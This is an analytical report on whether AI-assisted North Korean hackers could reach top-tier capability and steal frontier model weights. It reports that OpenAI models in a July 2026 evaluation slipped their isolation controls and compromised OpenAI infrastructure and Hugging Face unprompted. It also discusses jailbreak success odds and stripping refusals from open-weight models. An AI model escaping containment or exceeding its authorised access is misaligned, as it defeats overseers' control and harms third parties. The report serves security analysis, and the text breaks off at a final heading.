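*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports Google's view that AI narrows the gap between weaker hackers and those of the strongest states. North Korea looks like a good test of this idea because its hackers are very good at deceiving people but have shown little sign of finding zero-days themselves.

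A model that can do original security research could look for new weaknesses in whatever software a victim runs and start again after each update, whereas a single update made the NSA's leaked EternalBlue exploit far less useful. Such a model could also stand in for specialists, whom North Korea would otherwise have to find and train from a small, closed population. RAND's benchmark for an OC5 operation is 1,000 people, many with rare skills. Extra runs of a model cost a few hundred dollars each, and since the Astra models needed no human help, the person starting them might not need much expertise.

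A model cannot provide the intercepted communications and decades of accumulated access behind an OC5 operation. It can write a spy's job application, but people still have to do the job and collect the money after a theft. The hackers would also need to know when to stop. A person who has watched a bank's staff for months learns which actions will attract attention, but no public test has yet measured whether the Astra models can judge this against an alert security team.

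RAND's definition of OC5 also requires skills years ahead of what is publicly known. If any customer can buy a skill for $168, it no longer puts anyone ahead, and the most capable states will have the same models plus their own experts. AI could therefore make North Korea much more dangerous in absolute terms without moving it up the ranking. The absolute level matters more to victims, though, because a company with poor defences is at risk even if many other groups could also break in.

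### What stands between North Korea and the strongest models

OpenAI does not offer its services in North Korea, but the hackers use them anyway. Genians found a program for disguising a user's location running on the same machine as the other tools, with ChatGPT open in the browser. The hackers can also create accounts in false names, as North Korea's IT workers routinely do. If they broke into a company that pays for a model, they might be able to use its account, and their activity would look like an ordinary customer's. Bans interrupt them, but they can open new accounts.

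The second obstacle is the model's own refusals. OpenAI says that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, a hacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and every refusal gives OpenAI another reason to examine the account. The company sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk and monitors them more closely. A long attack would also need many answers. The safeguards are therefore probably a serious obstacle to using Astra from start to finish, as the institute did. They do much less to stop small questions that could equally come from a system administrator, such as the one about the antivirus program.

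Neither obstacle applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. There is no account to close, and whoever runs the model can remove its refusals by further training. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones. The institute has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how an open one would do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, so one generation can make a large difference. But if the lag stays at several months, an open model with abilities like Astra's could appear during 2027. North Korea would then need enough computing power to run it, which hackers who have stolen billions of dollars could rent through an intermediary or a front company, though the provider might notice what they were doing.

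The same models also help defenders. A company can use one to test its own network, with permission, full documentation and no need to hide, and can repeat the test after each change. It can also use the strongest models legally, while North Korean hackers must get past bans and refusals. Google already sells this kind of help, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes how it uses Gemini to counter automated attacks.

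But finding a flaw does not fix it, and many organisations take weeks to install security updates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wants organisations to install updates within hours and expose less to the internet. The agency also asked them to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

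Attackers show early signs of moving faster. According to EconoTimes, Google counted an average of 11 zero-day exploits a month from January to August 2026, up from eight a month in 2025, and the August count was 22. Part of the rise may come from better detection, and Google's figures do not show how many of the exploits involved AI or North Korea.

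## What the stolen sums show about skill

Chainalysis counted about $29 million in cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers in 2017, and TRM Labs counted about $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026. That 250-fold rise is the main reason to expect top-tier hacking from North Korea soon, but the amount stolen depends on much besides skill.

### The yearly totals

The two tracing companies publish the most widely quoted totals, in billions of dollars:

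| Year | Chainalysis | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.03 | No separate figure |
| 2018 | 0.52 | About 1.5 for 2018 to 2021 together |
| 2019 | A few hundred million dollars | |
| 2020 | About 0.3 | |
| 2021 | A few hundred million dollars | |
| 2022 | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| 2023 | 0.66 (first published as 1.0) | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 1.34 | Nearly 0.8 |
| 2025 | 2.02 | About 1.7 |
| 2026, to the end of October | A little over 7 | 7.4 |

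Several of these figures are calculated from reported ones. The early Chainalysis figures come from Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році*, which gives no exact sums for 2019 to 2021. BeInCrypto reports that the 2025 total was about 570 percent above 2020's, which puts 2020 near $300 million. For TRM's figures, CoinDesk (2024) reported almost $3 billion over the six years to the end of 2023, and subtracting 2022 and 2023 leaves about $1.5 billion for the four years before. For 2025, TRM Labs attributes to North Korea 64 percent of the $2.7 billion stolen worldwide.

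Chainalysis's 2026 figure also comes from subtracting earlier years from a running total. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026) puts the company's total for suspected North Korean thefts from 2021 to 29 October 2026 at $13.24 billion. According to the article, nobody had said whether this included the Binance theft, which began that day. The total must include it, because the years before 2026 account for only about $6 billion, and no other theft in 2026 was large enough to make up the difference.

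### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the amount North Korea stole in 2022 range from $630 million to $1.65 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that UN experts got the lowest estimate from South Korean authorities and a figure of more than $1 billion from an unnamed security firm. The experts thought that swings in cryptocurrency prices had probably affected both figures.

The totals depend partly on when a company prices the stolen coins. Chainalysis values them at the time of the theft, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea Drives $2B Crypto Theft Year, Pushing All-Time Total to $6.75B*. The Ronin coins rose from $540 million to $625 million before anyone noticed the theft. TRM Labs probably uses the higher value, which better fits its published total for the five largest thefts. But this $85 million difference explains little of the $800 million gap between the two companies' totals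 for 2022, so they must disagree about which thefts were North Korean.

Attributions to North Korea can change. The Record (2024) reported Chainalysis's first estimate for 2023, $1 billion stolen in 20 incidents. A year later, Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) cut the sum to $660.5 million because the company had decided that certain large hacks were probably not North Korean. The number of incidents stayed at 20 because Chainalysis had also added some smaller thefts. TRM Labs' *Inside North Korea's Crypto Heists* (2023) argued that a widely quoted total of $3 billion probably included several large misattributed hacks.

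The totals can also be too low. American prosecutors blame North Korean hackers for taking $75 million from NiceHash in December 2017, more than twice Chainalysis's total for North Korean thefts that year. One wrong attribution can lead to another, because analysts often link a new theft to an old one when the thieves mix the proceeds. Chainalysis connected the Binance theft to North Korea partly because the coins had been mixed with those from Bitget.

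Counting small thefts raises the number of incidents much more than the total stolen. TRM Labs counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, and its *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) put the total at just over $6 billion in spring 2026. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites an independent researcher, Taylor Monahan, who documented 263 thefts between 2016 and early 2026, many of them from individuals and small projects. Those totaled $6.75 billion, about a tenth more than TRM Labs' figure.

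### How much one theft changes the trend

In its latest totals, published the day after the Binance theft, TRM Labs attributes $12.8 billion in thefts since 2017 to North Korea. Five of those thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) account for $9.1 billion. The other 95 brought in $3.7 billion, an average of about $39 million each. Without Binance, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, roughly half of Chainalysis's figure for 2025.

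The next table shows each year's total, in billions of dollars, without the largest theft. The totals come from Chainalysis through 2025 and from TRM Labs for 2026. For 2023, the theft removed is the largest that the FBI has publicly attributed to North Korea.

| Year | Total | Largest theft | Total without it | Change in the total | Change without the largest theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.65 | Ronin, 0.54 | 1.11 | | |
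| 2023 | 0.66 | Atomic Wallet, 0.10 | 0.56 | −60% | −50% |
| 2024 | 1.34 | DMM Bitcoin, 0.31 | 1.03 | +103% | +84% |
| 2025 | 2.02 | Bybit, 1.46 | 0.56 | +51% | −46% |
| 2026, to October | 7.4 | Binance, 6.36 | 1.04 | +266% | +86% |

Over the four years from 2022 to 2026, the total stolen grew by a factor of about 4.5, or roughly 45 percent a year. Without each year's largest theft, it shrank by about 2 percent a year. If only the Binance theft, which took place on a single evening in October, is left out, the total fell by about 11 percent a year.

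TRM Labs' total for 2022 is much lower, leaving only $200 million to $300 million after subtracting the Ronin theft. From that base, thefts other than the largest grew by 35 to 47 percent a year. So whether these smaller thefts have grown since 2022 depends on which company is right about a few medium-sized ones that year, and outsiders cannot check.

Leaving out the largest thefts understates what North Korea earns. It also ignores some evidence of skill, since the hackers chose those targets, spent months on them and succeeded. The calculation only tests whether there is a steady trend to project forward, and three record thefts in five years are too few to establish one. When thefts vary this much in size, the record also tends to rise as more of them occur, even if the thieves are no better than before.

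A single large theft can also distort averages and market shares. Chainalysis puts the average North Korean theft at $50.65 million in 2021 and $185.65 million in 2026. The 2026 average implies about 39 thefts, and without the Binance theft the others would average roughly $20 million, less than half the 2021 level.

TRM Labs says North Korea's share of all stolen cryptocurrency rose from 7 percent in 2020 to 85 percent in 2026. The share was 76 percent at the end of April and had fallen to 66 percent by the end of June, based on the figures in RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. Excluding the Binance theft from both the North Korean and worldwide totals lowers the 2026 share to about 44 percent, well below the 64 percent of 2025.

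### What else raises the sums

Cryptocurrency prices explain some of the rises and falls. Fortune (2023) attributed that year's drop in thefts largely to lower prices. But prices cannot explain the jump in 2026. The bitcoins stolen from DMM Bitcoin in May 2024 were worth about $68,000 each, and those stolen from Binance in November 2026 were worth about $65,000. Ether was worth roughly $3,000 at the time of the Ronin theft and less than $1,800 when the Binance thieves were moving their ether.

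A hacker whose skill stays the same will steal more each year if the biggest victims keep more money in fewer places. In 2025 the three largest thefts worldwide made up 69 percent of everything stolen from cryptocurrency companies, according to the Chainalysis findings that Asia Times reprinted.

Weak controls helped too. Neither Ronin nor Binance had a limit that would have turned a disaster into an ordinary loss.

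It is harder to tell whether the hackers are trying more often. Chainalysis counted 20 successful North Korean thefts in 2023 and 47 in 2024, then reported a dramatic fall in frequency in 2025. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* counts 79 incidents in 2025, presumably because it includes more of the small ones. TRM Labs sees no rise in the number of major attacks. But these are all counts of successes. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) cites the American security company CrowdStrike, which also tracks attempts, as saying that one North Korean group tripled its pace in late 2025 and targeted at least 21 cryptocurrency and financial technology firms within two months. Binance's count of 57 blocked attempts in 2026 also suggests that the hackers are trying more often. If they now try many more companies, they will sometimes find a rich one with a gap in its defences.

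The state's priorities may also affect the totals. Chainalysis found that the average daily amount stolen by North Korea fell by about 54 percent after 1 July 2024, days after Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a defence pact in Pyongyang. The company suggested that the alliance might have changed the hackers' activities, but warned that the timing could be a coincidence. Any such change did not last, since North Korea stole $1.5 billion from Bybit eight months later.

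### Comparing the operations directly

A better test of skill is to look at what the hackers did in each operation.

| Operation | Way in | Exploits | Time before the attack | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSeoul, 2013 | Probably deceptive emails, then stolen passwords | None known | Seven weeks to eight months | Reused old programs and relays |
| Sony, 2014 | Deceptive emails | None known | About two months inside | Logged in directly from North Korean addresses |
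| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Emails from a false job applicant | None known | About eleven months inside | Badly formatted orders; a misspelled charity |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A flaw in Windows | Borrowed: the NSA's leaked tool | Hours | A shutdown check that a stranger could trigger |
| Ronin, 2022 | A false job offer | None known | Under three months | None known in the break-in |
| DMM Bitcoin, 2024 | A false coding test at a supplier | None known | About two months | None known |
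| Bybit, 2025 | A supplier's developer | None known | 17 days | Altered code survived in the signers' browsers |
| Drift, 2026 | Personal contacts with staff | None known | About six months of contact | None known |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | Two compromised servers | None known | Not public | Left coins where others could freeze them |
| Binance, 2026 | Tampered software, then a false interview | None known | Five months, with one interruption | Staff caught the first infection; issuers froze many coins |

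In most of these cases the hackers deceived an employee or a supplier's employee, as they did in both 2014 and 2026. Their lures have become much more elaborate, going from a fake résumé emailed to sixteen addresses in 2015 to interviews over live video in 2026.

They went further with Drift. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* describes intermediaries, not North Koreans, who attended industry conferences under complete professional identities, befriended people who worked on the platform and deposited millions of dollars to look credible. TRM Labs thinks such meetings may be unprecedented in North Korean cryptocurrency theft. This resembles traditional spying more than hacking, and it needs money, organisation and people who can travel.

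It is less clear that the hackers have become more patient. They were already patient by 2015, before they had made much money from it. The bank thieves FireEye studied stayed inside a network for about five months on average. Most of the largest cryptocurrency thefts took less time, and the Bybit theft took under three weeks from the first infected computer.

They seem to understand a wider range of victims' systems than they once did. In 2016 the programmers already knew SWIFT's software well enough to falsify its database and printouts. They have since mastered many other unfamiliar systems, some of which had existed for only a year or two. The two thefts of April 2026 are good examples.

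Drift runs on the Solana blockchain, where a signed transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds. A Solana feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so that people can sign on an offline device. The thieves persuaded members of Drift's Security Council, which controls its settings, to sign routine-looking transactions in advance. Meanwhile they created a worthless token and traded it among their own accounts to give it a price, so that Drift accepted it as collateral for loans. On 27 March the council's rules changed to require only two of five signatures and no waiting period. TRM Labs describes this as Drift's own change, which the thieves then exploited, while the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says the thieves made it. On 1 April the thieves sent the stored transactions and emptied the platform in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

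KelpDAO's tokens could move between blockchains through a bridge. Before the bridge released tokens on one side, a program called a verifier checked several servers to confirm that the matching tokens on the other side were gone. The hackers took over two of these servers and changed their software to report false records, then flooded the rest with traffic until the verifier fell back on the two they controlled. KelpDAO had set up its bridge to rely on a single verifier, so one false answer was enough to release tokens worth $292 million. The July 2009 attack on American and South Korean websites had consisted only of traffic floods, but at KelpDAO a flood was one step in a plan that depended on knowing exactly how the verifier would react.

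These are real advances, but the more sophisticated thefts did not always bring in more money. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* rates the sophistication of the Ronin theft as medium, Bybit as high and Drift as extreme, yet Drift brought in the least, under half as much as Ronin. The rating may overstate Drift's sophistication, since it partly reflects patience and expense, but it is hard to argue that robbing Drift was easier than robbing Ronin.

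The hackers also make fewer visible mistakes when they take the money. Part of this apparent improvement comes from stealing cryptocurrency, because no second bank reviews the transfer. In the Bangladesh theft, a second bank questioned an order that misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". The hackers are still careless after a theft. After the KelpDAO theft, they left 30,766 ether, worth about $75 million, on the Arbitrum network, whose security council froze it. TRM Labs called this lapse almost inexplicable. Six months later, the same council caught some of the Binance coins.

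A stronger argument for growing skill is that the victims' defenses have also improved. Bybit's multi-signature cold wallet and Binance's divided keys were much harder to rob than the exchanges of 2018. Hackers whose skills had not improved would have had less and less success. North Korea's hackers have kept up, so by this measure their skill has grown steadily since 2017. But nothing in the table suggests that it has grown nearly as fast as the sums stolen.

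The table leaves out undiscovered operations. A theft of cryptocurrency soon becomes public because the coins are gone, but a spy who copies documents may leave no sign. RAND (2024) warns that most of the advanced groups persist for years before anyone finds them, so known cases understate what they can do. North Korea's best work may be among the spying that has not come to light. The same is true of every other country that hacks, so undiscovered spying makes North Korea's absolute skill level uncertain but gives little information about how it compares with the others.

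### Zero-days and the 3CX compromise

The best public evidence of technical skill comes from outside the record thefts. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers posing as security researchers had infected real ones through a blog. The victims were running up-to-date versions of Windows and Chrome, which implied that the hackers had used an unknown flaw. In early 2022 two North Korean groups exploited a Chrome flaw for more than a month before Google fixed it. In 2024 the Czech security company Avast found that Lazarus had used an unknown flaw in a driver that comes with Windows to install FudModule, a rootkit that hides deep inside the operating system and can blind security software. The AppleJeus group used the same rootkit that August after getting in through a previously unknown flaw in Chromium.

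These cases show that the hackers can obtain zero-days and use them competently, but not that they find many themselves. The campaign against security researchers may have been an attempt to steal their discoveries, since they often have unpublished flaws on their computers. RAND lists finding individual zero-days and having access to them at scale as separate methods of attack, and its experts disagreed a good deal about how feasible the second is. The handful of publicly known North Korean cases over several years fits the method of finding individual zero-days.

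The compromise of 3CX, which makes telephone software for more than 600,000 companies, is probably the most impressive operation. In March 2023, security companies noticed malware in the official 3CX program, which carried a valid digital signature. The American security firm Mandiant traced the intrusion to a 3CX employee who had installed X_Trader, a program for trading futures, on a personal computer. The hackers had already broken into the company that made X_Trader and tampered with the program. Mandiant said it had never seen one attack on a software supplier lead to another.

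The hackers could have used that access to attack a vast number of companies, but Kaspersky found their final backdoor on fewer than ten machines. They showed a particular interest in cryptocurrency firms and were far more selective than in WannaCry, six years earlier. However, security software detected the tampered program within weeks, and the hackers lost the whole channel. No one has shown that a record theft came out of it. The operation would fit OC4 on RAND's scale, but it earned little compared with the Ronin theft, which began with a fake job interview.

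### Outside rankings and budget estimates

Governments and research institutes have also tried to judge North Korea's overall ability. American intelligence agencies do so every year in a threat assessment for Congress, which draws on classified information but gives no scores. The February 2024 edition called the North Korean program sophisticated and agile. The March 2025 edition focused on money, saying North Korea was stealing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in cryptocurrency to pay for its military. Neither ranked North Korea with China, which the agencies regarded as the most active and persistent threat to American networks.

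The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, sorted fifteen countries into three tiers in June 2021. It assessed each country qualitatively under seven headings, including strategy, intelligence, defence, international influence and offensive ability. Only the United States reached the first tier. China, Russia, Britain, Israel and three others made up the second. North Korea was in the third, with countries such as Iran, India and Vietnam.

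Harvard's Belfer Center ranked thirty countries in its 2022 National Cyber Power Index, which combines a government's intent with its ability, as measured from public data, across eight objectives. North Korea ranked first for raising money but outside the top ten overall.

Both rankings measure national power, which includes a country's technology industry, its laws and the security of its own networks. North Korea has little of any of these, but its hackers do not need them to rob an exchange in Dubai. Its low overall places are therefore a poor guide to what its best team could do, and both rankings are older than the Bybit theft, the 3CX compromise and the largest AI gains. The rankings are more useful for showing that analysts who looked beyond the stolen money did not consider North Korea a first-rank power.

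Estimates of spending are even weaker. RAND quotes a figure of $400 million to $800 million a year, which is based on an assumed military budget of about $4 billion. The figure dates from 2015, before the Bangladesh theft and before the hackers had stolen any cryptocurrency. RAND puts the American defence department's 2020 budget for cyber operations at $3.7 billion or more, between five and nine times as much, with another $2.6 billion for training.

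The thefts have since far exceeded the estimate. Finance.ua notes that the $7.4 billion stolen in 2026 is nearly half of North Korea's annual economic output, which the UN put at $16.45 billion in 2023. Much of that money is frozen, and brokers will take a share of the rest. Nobody outside North Korea's government knows how much goes to the hackers and how much to missiles, which American agencies believe are the main use of the money.

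Estimates of staff numbers are only slightly more reliable. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites a US Army estimate of about 7,000 people in all of North Korea's cyber units, while the FBI director has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A single operation on the scale of RAND's OC5 benchmark, with 1,000 people working for several years, would occupy about a seventh of North Korea's cyber staff.

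## Whether North Korea could reach the top tier while frontier weights are worth stealing

People who expect North Korea to steal a frontier AI model, one of the most advanced of its day, usually argue from the trend. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. North Korean hackers have become steadily more skilled since 2013.
2. They will go on improving.
3. The improvement will carry them to the top tier, OC5 on RAND's scale.
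4. They will get there while the weights of frontier models are still worth stealing.

Even if one of these is false, North Korea might still steal a model, because a theft might not take a top-tier operation.

### How fast the hackers have climbed

The evidence that North Korea's hackers have steadily improved is fairly good, as long as skill isn't measured by the amount stolen. But most of the improvement is in deceiving employees and learning how cryptocurrency companies approve transfers. Posing as a recruiter would be as useful against an AI company as it was against Binance, but knowing how Solana stores signed transactions would not help.

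RAND's scale allows a very rough estimate of how fast the program has improved. DarkSeoul, in 2013, looked like OC3. If the 3CX compromise of 2023 was the program's first clear OC4 operation, the hackers took ten years to move up one level, and at that pace they would reach OC5 in about 2033. If the bank thefts of 2015 and 2016 already counted as OC4, the hackers improved faster at first but have stayed at that level for the ten years since. Neither reading points to OC5 this decade. The step to OC5 is also larger, because RAND's benchmark budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

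North Korea's hackers will probably keep improving, since they have more money and experience than ever. The main reason for doubt is that fake job interviews pay much better than technically harder work such as the 3CX compromise, so managers responsible for revenue have no obvious reason to spend years on harder techniques.

An order from Kim Jong Un to steal an AI model would change that. North Korea's government has kept a small elite working on nuclear weapons and missiles for decades, through sanctions and repeated failures, so it can pursue a hard technical goal that brings in no money.

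### Attacks that only the strongest operations can carry out

A better test of whether OC5 is within reach is to ask what an OC5 operation can do that weaker ones cannot. Nevo and colleagues scored 38 ways of getting closer to a company's model weights. Nine of them have less than a 20 percent chance of success at OC3 and below, and a better chance at OC4 or OC5. (Nevo and colleagues count eight, probably because a military takeover becomes more feasible only at OC5.)

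| Attack | Chance at OC4 | Chance at OC5 | North Korea's public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a spy among job applicants | 40–60% | Over 80% | Its IT workers have won many jobs under false names |
| Using leverage over the whole organisation | 40–60% | Over 80% | Threats led Sony to cancel a film's release, but there is no known case of pressure for access |
| Getting past physical access controls | 40–60% | Over 80% | None known |
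| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% | None known against a company |
| Breaking into protected hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% | None known |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | 20–40% | 40–60% | None known |
| Reconstructing weights by querying the model | 20–40% | 40–60% | None known |
| Planting a backdoor in a product or protocol that controls access | 20–40% | 20–40% | Tampered with 3CX's telephone software, which does not control access |
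| Military takeover | Under 20% | 20–40% | None |

North Korea has a strong public record in only one row. Its IT workers have repeatedly been hired at large American companies, which RAND's experts thought an OC3 operation would rarely manage. That deserves some weight, but Nevo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it brings the thief closer to the weights, and a remote programmer at an ordinary company is far from them. No public case shows such a worker using a job to reach a frontier model.

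The scores also show where OC4 and OC5 differ. For 14 of the 38 attacks, including deceiving employees, exploiting individual zero-days and tampering with suppliers' software, the chance of success is the same at both levels. It rises by two steps on the five-step scale for only six:

- placing a job applicant
- using leverage over the organisation
- obtaining access that the organisation itself approves
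- getting past physical access controls
- armed break-in
- reaching a network that has no outside connection

Nearly all of these depend on people, places and political power. North Korea is weak in all three, at least in the United States, where it has no embassy, only a mission to the United Nations in New York. It has run physical operations abroad, including the killing of Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, but Malaysia let North Koreans in without a visa at the time.

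The closest North Korea is publicly known to have come to breaking into an isolated network was in 2016. The following year Rhee Cheol-hee, a South Korean lawmaker, said that North Korean hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, including war plans, from a military data centre. The military's internal network was supposed to be separate from the internet, but maintenance workers had mistakenly left the two connected. Finding and using that connection took patience, but the hackers did not have to cross a real air gap.

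Two other attacks, using zero-days at scale and tapping communications, separate OC3 from OC4. An OC3 operation has a 20 to 40 percent chance of carrying out either one, compared with 60 to 80 percent for an OC4 operation. North Korea has used a handful of zero-days over several years and has no known record of wiretapping abroad.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The hackers may also have had better tools than they used, since they wouldn't have needed them where a fake interview was enough to get in.

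Still, investigators have sometimes seen activity the hackers didn't mean to reveal. FireEye found an operator shopping for an exploit on a public forum in 2015, and Genians found Kimsuky's operators reading beginners' tutorials in 2026. These were different units, and neither is necessarily North Korea's best, but they don't look like parts of a secretly top-tier program.

### How long frontier weights will be worth stealing

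Forecasts of when AI will match human experts differ by more than a decade, even among people who follow the field closely.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | About a year |
| Demis Hassabis, founder of DeepMind | October 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years | Two to three years |
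| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 | Two to four years |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation | About 13 years |

Legg's figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, and Hassabis's from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Patel's new forecast is in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*; he had earlier expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away or more. Erdil spoke in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

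These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do and don't give a date when theft will stop being worthwhile. Weights might be most valuable just when a model first matches the best experts. The forecasts imply a deadline only if the first owners of such a model would soon be so far ahead, or guard it so closely, that a later theft would change little, which is plausible but far from certain.

With that assumption, the three shorter forecasts leave one to four years, which is too little time for a program that climbs one level in ten years. Erdil's median leaves 13 years, about as long as the time from DarkSeoul to Binance, so an OC5 operation in 2033 would come well before the end of it. The argument from the trend is therefore strongest if AI develops slowly. Anyone who expects AI to match human experts within a few years, and still thinks North Korea could reach the top tier in time, has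 to explain why its hackers would improve much faster than they have so far.

The period could also end early. Nevo and colleagues point out that there is no benefit in guarding copies of a model once its developer has published it. A thief today gains a lead of some months over the best downloadable model. If open-weight models caught up, stolen weights would be worth almost nothing to North Korea. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and opposes such bans. A ban would make no difference here, because hackers in Pyongyang could still download the models.

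But a few months can matter a lot. On the AI Security Institute's hardest network, one generation of models failed and the next succeeded. If AI speeds up AI research, as Patel expects, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in ability.

Companies are also holding some models back. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted more time to build safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei said it might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Before a model is released, outsiders cannot pay for access or get around its refusals, so they can use it only by stealing it. A delay that protects the public from misuse therefore makes the weights more tempting to steal while it lasts.

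### Ways to reach the top tier sooner

Stolen money is the most obvious shortcut. The Binance thieves still had $2.35 billion in their wallets in late November, more than the whole budget in RAND's OC5 benchmark. RAND's illustrative estimate of an attack's cost includes a hypothetical Chrome exploit that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. At such prices North Korea could afford many zero-days, if it found willing sellers.

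In giving its example, RAND warns that one more operation costs little for a state that already has the people, the infrastructure and the stockpile. North Korea would have to pay for all of that first. Other tools are already cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device, though the hard part is getting the cable to the right desk.

Russia or China could supply North Korea with tools or access, but there is no public sign that either has. A government that could get into an AI company would also have good reason to keep the weights for itself.

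AI is the most promising route. When Nevo and colleagues scored the attacks in 2024, they marked several as likely to change very quickly, including deceiving employees, cracking passwords and attacks aimed at AI systems, but neither kind of zero-day attack. Two years later the Astra models were doing original security research without human help. A model like that could plausibly raise an OC3 team's chance of using zero-days at scale towards the OC4 figure.

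It would do much less for the step from OC4 to OC5, because a model cannot get past a guard or put political pressure on a company. That could change if Patel is right about 2030. A model equal to the best experts in every field could do the work of most of the 1,000 specialists in the OC5 benchmark. North Korea would then need to supply only the physical work and the access built up over time.

The hackers can improve faster in the worlds where AI advances fastest, so a short deadline weakens the trend argument less than it first seems. But in those worlds the AI companies have the strongest models first, and can use them to strengthen their own defences before anyone else can attack with them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. How much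 that protects a company depends on whether it uses the time to find and fix its weaknesses.

### What AI companies say they can resist

RAND pairs each of its five levels of attacker with a security level, so a company at Security Level 3 should stop most OC3 operations. If the leading companies are only at that level, North Korea would need at most OC4 capability to steal their weights, and whether it reaches OC5 in time hardly matters.

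Most companies promise to protect weights, but few details are public. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluator METR, found provisions on weight security in eleven companies' policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, and a rule that more than one person must approve access to unreleased weights. By default, OpenAI runs models in closed environments with limited outgoing connections, and it screens staff and hires outsiders to test its defences. These controls are sensible, and several would have helped at Binance, where one developer's credentials were enough. But OpenAI does not say what kind of attacker they should stop, so outsiders cannot place the company on RAND's scale.

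When Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 in May 2025, it described the security controls as a way to prevent the theft of weights. But its policy excluded some groups from the attackers those controls were meant to stop: state-sponsored programs that specifically targeted the company, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. A North Korean operation against Anthropic would clearly have been excluded. Anthropic reasoned that the model should not add much to the harm such attackers could already do. That was reasonable for a model from 2025, but it is much harder to defend for one that can take over a well-secured network. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness, and it puts preventing theft of its models under the first heading.

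In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said that any weights left its systems. The models started inside OpenAI's systems, a great advantage over an outside thief. But North Korean hackers are good at getting inside, and if they could run a comparable model from there, they would face some of the same barriers.

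On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains what it has changed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July events made clear that walling off the computers on which a very capable model runs is not enough to contain it. OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Training runs without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

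OpenAI designed these measures mainly to keep models from escaping, and they only partly protect against theft. Cutting the connection helps with both, since a thief who reaches an offline cluster still has to find a way to send the file out. Stopping a job within 35 seconds would not recover a copy someone had already made. And a company cannot keep a released model offline, because its servers have to answer customers.

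RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* gives some idea of what full protection would require. It concludes that companies might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication to protect the know-how behind AI models against highly capable states. Some of these measures could take years and need government support. A company that has not started by the end of 2026 would be unlikely to finish before the dates that Legg and Hassabis expect.

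### The Cathedral intrusion

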